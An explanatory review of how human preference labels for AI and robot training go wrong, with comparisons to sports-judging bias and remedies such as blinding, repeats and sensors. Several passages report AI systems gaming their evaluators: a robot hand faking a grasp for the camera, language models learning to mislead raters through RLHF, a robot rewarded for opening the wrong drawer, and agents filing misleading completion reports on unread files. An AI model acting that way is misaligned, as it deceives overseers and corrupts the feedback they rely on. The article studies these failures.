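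The combined readiness votes still ranked the six agents much as Wu and colleagues' automatic score did, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. Raters also preferred GPT-6 Astra's rooms to Claude Opus 5.5's on readiness, and the simulated robot opened a larger share of the doors and drawers in Astra's rooms (93.8% against 68.8%). Each agent received 100 votes, so many individual errors could cancel out. However, the raters' material included recordings of the simulated robot trying to open things. Raters may have got the order right by watching those attempts, in which case the result would be little evidence that they can judge readiness from the room itself.

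### Preferences that contradict the reward

In a simulation, researchers can compare people's labels with a reward or success check that the computer calculates. When the two conflict, the person may have made a mistake, or may have noticed something the formula leaves out.

Lyu and colleagues' data strongly favour the second explanation for household tasks. The simulator's built-in checks matched the human labels on only 69.09% of attempts. They accepted 22% of attempts that people called failures and rejected 37% of those that people called successes. In one case, the check accepted a mug lying on its side because it was near the coffee dispenser. In another, the robot turned up the heat under a kettle when it was supposed to lower it, and the check accepted the attempt because the knob was still within the range it counted as low.

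Annotators contradicted the simulator on 31% of attempts, but rarely through carelessness. If these had been independent slips, two annotators would have agreed with each other on only about 57% of attempts (0.69² + 0.31²). They agreed on 95.4%, so they must usually have contradicted the simulator on the same attempts.

The choice of check also changed which robot model looked best. Lyu and colleagues tested four other models with both the built-in checks and their new automatic judge. The two methods disagreed on 8,677 attempts, and reviewers who knew neither verdict agreed with the new judge 95.42% of the time. One model ranked second under the built-in checks but last under the new judge.

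Conflicts between a rater's preference and the reward are harder to interpret when people compare short clips of movement. One widely used set of human preference labels covers Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated hand must turn a pen to a target position. A rater who prefers the clip with the lower reward may have made an error in judging the pen's angle, which is difficult to see when fingers cover it. But the rater may also have preferred a secure grip to a pen that was briefly at the right angle and about to fall, in which case the label contains information that the reward lacks.

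Training results don't settle the matter. Yang and colleagues compared three methods that learn from the Adroit labels by measuring their average return, the total simulator reward per attempt.

| Recorded attempts used for training | DPPO | LiRE | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-human | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
| Pen-cloned | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |

Two of the methods did well, so the labels don't prevent a robot from earning a high reward. But the result also depends on the method. The third did badly with human labels for the same task, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to its need for clips that appear in several comparisons.

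A high return might not require good labels. Yang and colleagues chose other tasks for their main experiments to avoid a problem known as the survival instinct, in which a robot trained on recorded attempts performs well even when its rewards are wrong. This can happen because the training method keeps the robot close to the recorded behaviour, which is mostly sensible.

A better test would have several people label the same clips, as Lyu and colleagues did with whole attempts. If raters contradict the reward on different pairs, most of the contradictions are probably errors. If they contradict it on the same pairs, they share either a preference or a misperception. Showing them the clips again from a better viewpoint, with the pen's target position marked, would help show which it is. Raters who had misjudged the pen's angle should change their minds, while those who cared about the grip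 should not.

### What went wrong?

Developers learn more from a label that identifies the fault than from one that only records a failure. Such labels are also harder to give, because the rater has to notice the fault, decide when it happened and choose the right name for it. In Flessas and colleagues' experiment, even the best international judges of rhythmic gymnastics reported only about 40% of the true errors.

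Xue and colleagues collected 2,394 labels of this kind for robot videos, using a different group of annotators from the eight who scored quality. Their full list has 12 types of fault, including poor gripper positioning, poor force control, a bad grasp and a collision with the surroundings.

An automatic detector provides indirect evidence about how consistent these labels are. The most accurate version trained by Xue and colleagues matched the annotators' labels on 92.5% of 239 short stretches of video that it had not been trained on. If the annotators had chosen the wrong label at random a fifth of the time, no detector could have matched them much more than 80% of the time, so random errors were probably uncommon. The result doesn't rule out consistent mistakes, such as calling every dropped object a bad grasp, because the detector would have learned those too. Labelling a short stretch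 is also easier than finding every fault in a whole video.

Faults can also overlap, so more than one label can be reasonable. If an object slips out of the gripper, the robot may have grasped it badly, squeezed it too weakly or both. Xue and colleagues needed a special rule to choose between these two faults when the detector found both. In their reference data, all 40 cases in which the robot appeared to misunderstand the instruction also involved a collision. They acknowledge that the total deduction in such cases is more certain than how it is divided between the faults. Two raters could give a robot the same low score but disagree about what its developers should fix.

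## Which of these biases should be expected in preference labels?

Research on sports judging suggests that preference labels will have several biases, and researchers have tested for some of them in people who rate AI output. The evidence is strongest that raters overlook errors in confident writing and that a visible majority sways them. Whether an answer appears on the left or the right seems to matter only slightly. Nearly all of the tests used written answers, so the findings are less certain for comparisons of robot videos.

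In this table, "tested" means an experiment varied the feature and measured how people's judgements of AI output changed. "Partly tested" means the evidence is indirect or covers only part of the prediction.

| Prediction for preference labels | When it should hold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree most about closely matched attempts | The instructions leave trade-offs open | Partly tested |
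| Knowing which model or laboratory produced an attempt shifts the label | Quality is hard to see directly | Partly tested |
| Left-right position shifts the label a little | The two attempts are nearly equal | Partly tested |
| Place in a session shifts the label a little | Raters use a scale as well as choosing | Apparently untested |
| Confident, fluent output earns undeserved credit | Checking for errors takes effort | Tested for text |
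| Fast behaviour earns undeserved credit | Carelessness leaves no visible trace | Partly tested |
| Ambitious behaviour earns undeserved credit | Raters can see what was attempted but not how well | Apparently untested |
| A visible majority pulls labels together | Raters see other people's choices first | Tested for text |

### Closely matched attempts

A judge who can easily rank competitors of widely varying skill may do little better than chance when comparing two close finalists. Raters comparing AI responses should have the same problem, because it comes from the small difference in quality.

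*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Three to five people compared two AI answers to the same prompt. They could call one answer slightly better, better or much better, but they couldn't call a tie. They also scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters' preferences cancelled out in about 55% of pairs. When the scores differed, the published figures imply that this happened in about 10%. The scores and the preferences came from the same people, so the test is not independent.

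The researchers then removed the pairs whose preferences cancelled out and those on which raters disagreed most, about 30% of the data. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of that increase was automatic, since removing disagreements raises agreement. A dataset can therefore look very reliable partly because the hard comparisons are missing.

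Judges in most sports also make larger errors on mediocre performances than on excellent ones. If raters do the same, two mediocre attempts will be harder to compare than two excellent ones with the same difference in quality. Suppose two routines deserve scores 0.3 apart. A judge will rank them correctly 98% of the time if the errors on each routine have a standard deviation of 0.1, as they might for excellent routines, but only 70% of the time if it is 0.4, as it might be for mediocre ones. The Bradley-Terry formula, with a single temperature for all pairs, gives both cases the same probability. Nobody seems to have checked whether preference labels show this pattern.

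Some disagreement about close pairs is a matter of taste. For *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), Zhang, Che and colleagues showed ten people 1,800 everyday scenes and asked which of five reasonable actions they would like a robot to take. Their choices differed substantially. However, the ten were not typical, because the researchers had picked them from a group of twenty for having the most different answers to a questionnaire on personality and attitudes.

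### Raters who contradict themselves

If raters disagree because their tastes differ, each rater should give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once. They used two public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. PRISM covers conversations with chatbots, and PluriHarms covers how harmful people think requests to an AI are.

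Some requests in PluriHarms had the same meaning but different wording. When the same rater scored two such requests, the scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In it, a chatbot answered "Hello" with a friendly greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such repeats and judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of them. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. The scores in these repeats all differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages don't show how common such ratings are overall.

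The results cast more doubt on vague questions than on preference labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues expect labels to be stable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already have a settled view and use an interface that doesn't distort it. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. For example, a rater asked whether a robot dropped a cup will probably give the same answer next week, but one asked which of two competent robots folded a towel "better" may weigh speed against neatness differently each time.

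Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is partly systematic. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, just as judges have little room to disagree about a nearly perfect routine.

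### Knowing who produced the work

Figure skating judges gave higher marks to skaters they knew. Similarly, a rater might favour an attempt from a respected laboratory, especially when the video doesn't clearly show how good the attempt was. Researchers have mostly tested a simpler label, which identifies the author as a person or an AI.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment on literary style in which people chose between passages written by humans and by AI. They chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. The texts were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference of 13.7 percentage points. Swapping changes both labels at once, so correct labels might shift choices by only about half as much compared with no labels.

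An "AI" label does not always lower ratings. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), the "human" label raised people's overall ratings of arguments, while the "AI" label made little difference. Ratings averaged 3.90 with the label "human", 3.14 with "AI" and 3.02 with no label, among the 415 participants who correctly remembered the label they had seen.

A label on the source can also change what people think of the source without changing what they think of the work. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that people usually find a text less persuasive when they believe an AI wrote it. But in one of the experiments, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated the source as less competent yet rated the advice just as highly.

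None of this shows how much seeing a model's name affects raters' judgments. Two large robot comparisons hid the names. For *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues had evaluators at seven universities run pairs of robot control programs one after the other, 612 times in all. The evaluators received only a network address for each program. For *RobotArena ∞* (2025), Jangir, Zhang and colleagues also hid the models' identities from the crowd workers who compared their videos. Hiding names is a sensible precaution, but it means these projects can't measure the bias. It also may not remove the bias entirely, because an experienced rater might recognise a model from the way it moves, as a judge recognises a skater.

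### Position and place in a session

When two answers appear side by side, a rater might favour one side regardless of content. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' data, raters overall preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that the answer people read last may make a stronger impression, but also that better models may have supplied the second answer more often.

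Most of the gap in favour of the second answer comes from weak preferences. Raters called the second answer "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. For stronger preferences, the figures were 23.1% and 21.7%. If much better models had often supplied the second answer, the gap should be larger among strong preferences than weak ones. It looks more like raters used position to break near-ties, though the same pattern could also occur if the second answer was often slightly better.

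Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested position bias more directly by showing crowd workers pairs of answers in both orders. The study counted how often workers chose the answer shown first both times, or the answer shown last both times. Random choice would produce each pattern about 25% of the time. For the human raters, the larger of the two figures was 20%.

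Position may still have had an effect. A rater who judged only the content would never choose the same position in both orders, so the rate would be 0%. The 20% could come from random changes of mind, in which case the rate for the other position would be similar, or from a preference for one position, in which case the other rate would be much lower. Koo and colleagues report only the higher rate, so their result can't distinguish the two explanations.

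A much larger dataset is no more decisive. Users of compar:IA, a French government website, vote for the better of two anonymous AI answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes in *What Wins a Vote?* and found that the answer in the first slot won 49.94% of the time. But the published dataset is balanced between the slots by construction, so a figure near 50% is little evidence of whether voters favour one slot.

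Concern about position bias may partly come from AI judges, whose bias can be much larger. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues contrast their gap of 5.1 percentage points with earlier results for such systems of between 25% and 75%. It is more reasonable to expect a gap of a few points from human raters. If responses are assigned to sides at random, the bias doesn't systematically favour either model, but it still makes labels for close pairs less accurate.

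There is less reason to expect a pair's position in the session to affect its label. Judges may avoid extreme marks early in a competition because they don't know what is coming, but raters who only choose the better of two videos have no extreme marks to avoid. The effect could return if raters also say how much better one attempt is, because they might be reluctant to call anything "much better" until they have seen several pairs. This would be easy to test by showing each rater the pairs in a different order.

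### Confidence, speed and ambition

The evidence that judges reward difficulty for its own sake is weak, but a related bias in judging text is well supported. Confident writing makes people think the content is accurate.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make AI models answer assertively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the answers and another marked specific kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although this may be because better answers sound more confident.

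The raters were paying attention. Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored it lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But raters also reported more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be accurate. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each type of error. Plessner's gymnastics judges may have done something similar when they expected a good routine.

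Length seems to matter less than confidence. Koo and colleagues' raters chose the longer answer 52% of the time. In the French votes, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for formatting, vocabulary and which model wrote it. Between two otherwise equal answers, the longer one would therefore also win about 52% of the time. The same difference in bold text went with 11% higher odds, or a win rate of about 53%. These votes are observational, and Zilinskas and colleagues point out that longer or better-organised answers may really be more useful.

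An agent can also earn credit by writing a fluent final report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The study didn't measure whether human raters believed the reports, but a rater who read nothing else couldn't have detected the missing work.

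With robots, speed could have the same effect as confident writing. *FARPLS* (2024) reports interviews with people as they compared videos of robots, in which they considered speed, path length, smoothness and how the robot grasped the object. They said they would also consider contact force, but they couldn't see it in the videos. If a robot works quickly by squeezing objects too hard, judges could therefore reward its speed without penalising the excess force.

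People don't always prefer a faster robot, though. In *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024), participants were almost evenly divided between preferring fast and slow movements. This makes a general bias towards speed unlikely, but the study measured what people liked, not whether speed made them overlook faults.

There is no comparable evidence that raters favour ambition, but an agent that rewrites a whole program may impress them more than one that changes only the three lines that needed changing. Researchers could test this by showing all raters the same finished work and varying only the stated difficulty of the task, as in the experiment proposed above for gymnastics judges.

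### Seeing what others chose

Gymnastics judges who can see their colleagues' marks shift their own marks towards them. Koo and colleagues tested raters for the same tendency by adding an invented statistic to some comparisons, such as a claim that 85% of people preferred one answer. Human raters sided with the supposed majority 47% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice under the researchers' scoring method.

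Some of this effect may have occurred because the statement drew attention to one answer. In another version, the added sentence gave an irrelevant detail, for example that one of the AI systems liked to eat oranges and apples. Raters chose the system mentioned 35% of the time, again compared with 25%. This suggests that 10 of the 22 extra percentage points came from the mention alone and the other 12 from the majority opinion.

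In the experiment, crowd workers compared short written answers, and a majority of 85% is unusually large. Raters might resist a majority of 55%, or one that contradicted something obvious in a video. But a real majority could be more persuasive than an invented one, because it is more often right.

### How rating AI differs from judging sport

Sports judges train for years, follow a detailed code and know that their federation may check their marks, whereas many raters have only brief instructions. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to watch two clips of a simulated robot and choose the one in which "better things happen". For one robot, they told contractors to put moving to the right first and use height to break ties.

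A short instruction such as "further to the right wins" can leave less room for opinion than the guidelines for a dressage pirouette. Untrained raters are likely to be most biased where the criteria are vague or where recognising a fault takes expertise. Training wouldn't remove every bias, since expert gymnastics judges were affected by their memory of earlier performances about as much as novices were.

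Choosing between two attempts avoids some problems with scales. A judge's constant harshness cancels out, and nobody has to decide what separates a 7 from an 8. Choices can also reveal differences that a coarse scale hides. When two answers had the same helpfulness score in Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' data, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. But judges must still weigh one quality against another, and all the biases described above can affect choices as well as scores.

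National bias, one of the best-documented problems in sport, should matter much less in preference labels. Raters seldom represent a country, and they may not care where a model comes from. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with an AI model after being told which country it supposedly came from. Their opinions moved towards the model's position by similar amounts whichever country they were told, although they had less human-like trust in the supposedly Chinese model before the conversation. The experiment measured persuasion, not ratings of quality. An employee comparing their company's own model with a competitor's would be a closer equivalent to a judge marking a compatriot.

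Raters also have more time. A gymnastics judge sees a vault only once, while a rater can pause a robot video, replay it or watch it from another camera. With software agents, a program can often test whether the code works, and a log shows which files the agent opened. These advantages help only if raters use them. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some users of the French website may not read both answers carefully before voting.

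### When AI systems learn what raters can't see

The most serious difference from sport is that developers train AI systems directly on the labels. Gymnasts also adapt to the scoring rules, as they did when FIG removed the limit on difficulty, but this takes years and they can attempt only a limited number of routines. An AI system can make thousands of attempts in one training run, and training reinforces whatever gets a high score. If raters can't see a fault, the system may learn to commit it more often.

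An early example comes from 2017 research by OpenAI and DeepMind. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices between short clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. But a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place itself in front of them instead, which looked like grasping from the camera's viewpoint. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

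More raters would not have helped, because they would all have watched from the same angle.

Something similar happens with text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained language models to win human approval and measured how often people misjudged whether the models' answers were correct. After training, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on one set of questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

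*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with robots, although the judge was an AI model and not a person. The researchers trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that rates robot videos. Each training run included 5,040 simulated attempts. The robot got better at opening the middle drawer, but it also opened the upper drawer by mistake more often. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with a signal from the simulator that showed whether the correct drawer was open. They then tested the trained programs on a physical robot, with 120 attempts for each row of this table.

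| Training | Opened the correct drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Two ordinary checks would have missed the problem: whether the robot succeeds more often, which it did, and whether the reward model scores successes higher than failures. Given a random success and a random failure from the simulated robot before this training, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures were obvious, with the robot achieving very little.

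Luo and colleagues explain that training replaces low-scoring attempts with higher-scoring ones of any kind. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it became more common along with real success.

A rater who had read the instruction would probably notice the wrong drawer, but the same process applies to any fault that people can't see. Suppose a robot completes a task cleanly on 10% of attempts, completes it with a grip that invisibly damages the object on another 10%, and obviously fails on the rest. Raters can't tell the first two outcomes apart, so they reward both equally. If training eliminates the obvious failures and keeps the other two outcomes equally common, every attempt will look successful, but half will damage the object.

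## What do label errors do to training, and what reduces them?

Extra labels would not have revealed the damaged objects in that last example, because every rater missed the same fault. They would have helped if the raters had only been careless. Careless mistakes weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A shared bias can reverse it, and more labels then make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

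### Careless errors and biased ones

Suppose raters prefer attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability *p*, but record the opposite of what they think on a random share *e* of pairs. Attempt 1 gets the label if a rater prefers it and records this correctly, or prefers attempt 2 and records that wrongly. The observed preference *q* is therefore

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

If *p* is 0.80 and raters get 20% of labels wrong, *q* is 0.68. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

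$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so careless errors shrink the lead of the better attempt without changing its direction. At *e* = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and beyond that they favour the worse attempt.

Label errors shrink the better attempt's lead, and a smaller lead takes more labels to detect. For two closely matched attempts, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is 1.6 times as many labels if 10% are wrong, 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

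Careless errors also distort the size of the differences between attempts, even when the ranking stays correct. In the Bradley-Terry formula with a temperature of 1, an error rate of 20% makes a true lead of 1 point look like 0.57 and a lead of 3 points look like 1.22. Suppose an excellent attempt is worth 1 point more than an ordinary one, and an attempt that breaks a glass is worth 3 points less than an ordinary one. A robot that maximises its average reward should try for an excellent attempt only if the risk of breaking the glass is below 25%. If it learned the two differences from these labels, it would accept a risk of up to 32%.

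Suppose raters record every preference correctly but add a bonus of 0.5 to flashy behaviour. A flashy attempt that is 0.3 worse than the other attempt should win 43% of comparisons, but the bonus makes it appear 0.2 better, so it wins 55%. This table shows the probability that a majority of labels favours the better attempt.

| Labels for the pair | 20% careless errors, no bias | Bonus of 0.5 for the worse attempt, no careless errors |
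|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% | 31% |
| 101 | 82% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.8% | 0.1% |

In the first case, raters choose the better attempt about 54% of the time, and in the second they choose the worse one 55% of the time. A developer who saw only the votes couldn't tell the cases apart. The bonus changes which attempt usually wins only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus, so bias does the most harm when attempts are closely matched. A flashy attempt that is 1 point worse would still lose most comparisons.

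### Adding errors on purpose

Yang and colleagues tested how careless labelling errors affect training. Instead of a human rater, they used a program that compared the true rewards of two clips and called a tie when they were close. They flipped some of its 2,000 labels at random and trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, walk, stand and jump. Performance declined only gradually as the share of flipped labels rose to 20%, and their method still beat the alternatives. In a further test, both their method and DPPO, the comparison method, performed worse as the share approached 50%.

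According to the formula, 2,000 labels with 20% flipped contain about as much information as 720 correct ones. In a separate experiment with a slightly different set-up, cutting the number of labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%, so a small loss from flipping 20% of labels is unsurprising.

The formula does not explain the results for Adroit Pen, the simulated hand that turns a pen. People's labels contradicted the simulator's reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. If these were random flips, the labels would favour the behaviour with the lower reward more often than not, yet two of the three training methods did well. Yang and colleagues conclude that label quality is the main limit on performance in this task. Flipping labels in a different task, with a four-legged robot, can't establish that, because the people who labelled Adroit Pen may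 have been judging something the reward leaves out.

Researchers also simulate less uniform errors. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, defined five types. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted them in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* for simulated users who label single clips as good or bad. Each clip has a score from 0 to 1 that reflects the user's priorities, and a user who makes no errors labels it good if the score is above 0.5.

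| Type of error | What the simulated user does | Milder setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Answers partly at random | Calls a perfect clip good 62% of the time | 56% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Last 10 of 50 steps have 65% of the weight | 80% of the weight |
| Mistake | Gives the opposite label | 10% of the time | 20% of the time |
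| Skip | Gives no label | 10% of the time | 25% of the time |
| Equal | Gives an undecided label near the threshold | Within 0.1 of it | Within 0.2 of it |

Each label received one type of error, chosen at random. These errors altered 16% of labels in the milder setting and 28% in the stronger one. With the stochastic type, the label is close to a coin toss even for a perfect clip, so this type must account for nearly half of the altered labels in the milder setting.

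None of the five types depends on how the behaviour looks. The simulated users know exactly how stable or energy-efficient a movement was, never mistake speed for skill, and always have an unblocked view of the gripper. The myopic type is the closest to a bias, because it consistently neglects the start of a clip, but it affects only one label in five. The simulated users also make their errors independently, whereas real raters who watch the same video from the same angle tend to miss the same faults.

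A training method that tolerates these errors may therefore still fail with biased labels. Some methods try to filter out labels that look wrong. If most raters favour a flashy but flawed attempt, such a filter could remove the labels of the few who noticed the flaw.

Researchers could also simulate bias easily. They could make the scripted rater give a bonus for speed, or hide contact forces from it, and count how often the trained robot commits the fault that the bias hides. Varying the size of the bonus would show how much bias each training method can tolerate.

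### Which remedy suits which error?

| Error | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention | More raters or more pairs | Rating time | Strong if errors are independent |
| Reputation | Hidden names | Very little | Reasonable precaution, size of benefit unknown |
| Left-right position | Random sides | Very little | Follows from the arithmetic |
| Careless or unskilled raters | Qualification test, repeated pairs | A few dozen extra judgements per rater | Good for finding people who guess |
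| Credit for ambition or confidence | Separate questions | More time per pair | Reveals hidden differences, effect on the bias uncertain |
| Faults that people can't see | Sensors, extra cameras, automatic checks | Equipment, and testing the checks | Depends on the accuracy of the check |
| Different tastes mistaken for lapses | Each rater's answers kept on record | Very little | Simulations only |

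### More raters or more pairs?

Xue and colleagues had eight people rate each of their 800 robot videos, for a total of 6,400 ratings. To justify using eight raters, they put the correlation between single raters, 0.821, into the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reliability | 0.821 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 0.958 | 0.973 | 0.976 |

A ninth rater would have added only 0.003 and required 800 more ratings. By the same calculation, three raters would probably have been enough for many purposes, since the other five added about 0.04 and required 4,000 ratings.

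Close comparisons need more raters, just as the women's vault final in Belgrade would have needed 21 judges to reach an ICC of 0.90. But adding raters does not remove an error they all share.

For training a reward model, it is often better to label more pairs once each than fewer pairs several times. Suppose each pair has one right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong 20% of the time. A majority of three raters is then wrong 10.4% of the time. By the measure above, 3,000 labels split three to a pair across 1,000 pairs are equivalent to roughly 630 correct labels, while one label on each of 3,000 pairs is equivalent to about 1,080. This assumes that new pairs take little effort to record. Several raters per pair are still necessary to measure agreement or to score individual attempts accurately.

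### Hidden names and random sides

In *RoboArena* (Atreya and colleagues), a central server picks two control programs at random for a blind comparison. An evaluator chooses a task, arranges the scene and runs both programs, returning the objects to nearly the same positions between runs. The evaluator then scores each attempt's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better attempt and writes down why.

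Blinding is particularly useful here because evaluators may have a stake in the result. Under the project's credit system, evaluators earn one comparison for a program of their own for each comparison they run. An evaluator who recognised their own program might favour it.

To test the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five programs on every task, making 4,284 attempts in total. About 100 paired comparisons were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from all these attempts. The full set of paired comparisons ranked the programs more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. The variety of tasks probably explains much of this advantage, and the study did not compare blind evaluators with informed ones. The ranking from all the attempts relied on the same evaluators' progress scores, so a bias they all shared would have affected both that ranking and the ones from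 paired comparisons. Atreya and colleagues also did not test what happens when an evaluator deliberately enters misleading labels.

Randomising which side each attempt appears on almost eliminates the effect of position bias. Suppose raters add 0.5 to the score of whichever attempt is on the left, and one attempt is really 0.3 better. It wins 69% of comparisons when it appears on the left and 45% when it appears on the right. With random sides it wins 57.0% overall, compared with 57.4% if raters had no position bias. The bonus for flashy behaviour was also 0.5, but a developer can't remove it this way because they can't randomise which attempt is flashy.

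Wang, Ruan and colleagues randomised which side each video appeared on for their AI judges. When they swapped the two videos, the judges kept the same preference in 91.5% of cases, with a slight tendency to favour the first video when the two were nearly equal. This doesn't measure the effect in people, but randomising takes so little effort that there is no reason to wait for better evidence.

### Finding weak raters

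Jangir and colleagues collected 8,749 comparisons of simulated robots from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers first had to correctly judge at least 8 of 10 video pairs in which the difference in performance was obvious. In the main study, they described what each robot did before choosing the better one or calling a tie. The researchers report that requiring a written explanation made the labels more accurate, but they don't say by how much.

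This test excludes most people who guess, since someone who picks one of the two videos at random has about a 5% chance of passing. It excludes fewer careless workers, because a person who is right on only 70% of these easy pairs still passes 38% of the time. It also doesn't measure whether a worker notices small faults. A better test would add pairs in which a slow review has confirmed a specific fault, such as a light collision visible from only one camera.

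Showing a rater some pairs twice measures carelessness during the work itself. The formula that links two raters' agreement to their accuracy also applies to one rater's two answers. A rater with a 10% error rate would therefore give the same answer both times on 82% of repeated pairs, and one with a 20% error rate on 68%. With 25 repeats, that is about 20 and 17 matching answers. Luck could easily account for a gap of three, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a rater over it. Someone who guesses would match on only 12 or 13.

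Repeats don't reveal bias. A rater who always prefers the faster robot is perfectly consistent.

### Separate questions

Raters who are asked only which attempt was better can give credit for speed, ambition or confidence without saying so. RoboArena's evaluators often gave two attempts the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because the robot acted more quickly or confidently. Such a preference may be sensible, or it may give credit that the attempt didn't earn. Atreya and colleagues recorded progress and preference separately, so a developer can at least find these cases and read the reasons.

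Xue and colleagues went further and based their score on named faults. Over 1,000 attempts each, the robot models SimVLA and StarVLA-OFT succeeded 94.3% and 94.2% of the time. An automatic detector trained on annotators' labels deducted an average of 4.33 points out of 100 from SimVLA for faults in its successful attempts, and 2.87 from StarVLA-OFT. The total scores were too close to establish which model was better, but each developer can see from the list of faults what to fix.

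A useful rating form for robot videos would cover success first, then safety, then the quality of the movement. It also needs a separate question about ambition, so that raters can record that a robot tried something difficult. The developer can then decide how much that should count, as in gymnastics, where each element has a published value.

A rater's answers to separate questions may not be independent, because the rater's general impression can influence all of them. Giving the questions to different people would help only partly, as with the separate panels in gymnastics. It would also take more rater time, since each person has to watch the video.

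### Measuring what raters can't see

The best way to detect a robot squeezing an object too hard is to measure the force. A simulator can record every contact, and a real robot can carry a force sensor in its gripper. Extra cameras help with faults that are visible only from some angles.

Some evidence suggests that measurements improve automatic judgements. Jangir and colleagues had an AI model score a robot's progress from images, data on the positions of the robot and objects, or both. The model's scores agreed better with people's when it received position data, particularly when that data covered both the robot and the objects. Because the researchers compared the model's scores with human ones, this result doesn't show that the model found faults people had missed.

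Automatic checks also make mistakes. In one set of simulated scenes, a robot earned a high automatic score by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be. Jangir and colleagues found this by examining what the robot had done. Xue and colleagues' detector samples two frames per second, so it could miss a very brief collision between frames. For household tasks, a simulator's built-in checks were wrong much more often than people were.

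Developers should therefore test a check before relying on it by having people slowly review a sample of its decisions. These reviewers should focus on cases where the check and the raters disagree, but they should also review a sample where the two agree, because both may have missed the same thing.

### Keeping disagreement on record

Suppose 60% of labels favour a fast robot and 40% a gentle one. This split could arise because everyone prefers the fast robot but raters make careless errors 40% of the time, or because 60% of raters value speed, 40% value gentleness, and nobody makes mistakes. A majority vote would record "fast" in both cases.

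Showing raters the same pair twice distinguishes the two explanations, because raters this careless would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time. Raters who agree with themselves much more often than with each other probably have different tastes. To check this, the developer needs to store who gave each label, not just the majority verdict.

Kim and colleagues tested a way to use such records. Their method sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and trains one reward model for each group. They simulated 30 users who each gave 50 or 100 labels and who weighted qualities such as stability and energy efficiency differently. Using three or five groups generally satisfied the users better than one shared model or 30 individual ones, on average and among the least satisfied 30%. A shared model mixes conflicting preferences together, and an individual model has too few labels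 to learn from. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers added the five types of error.

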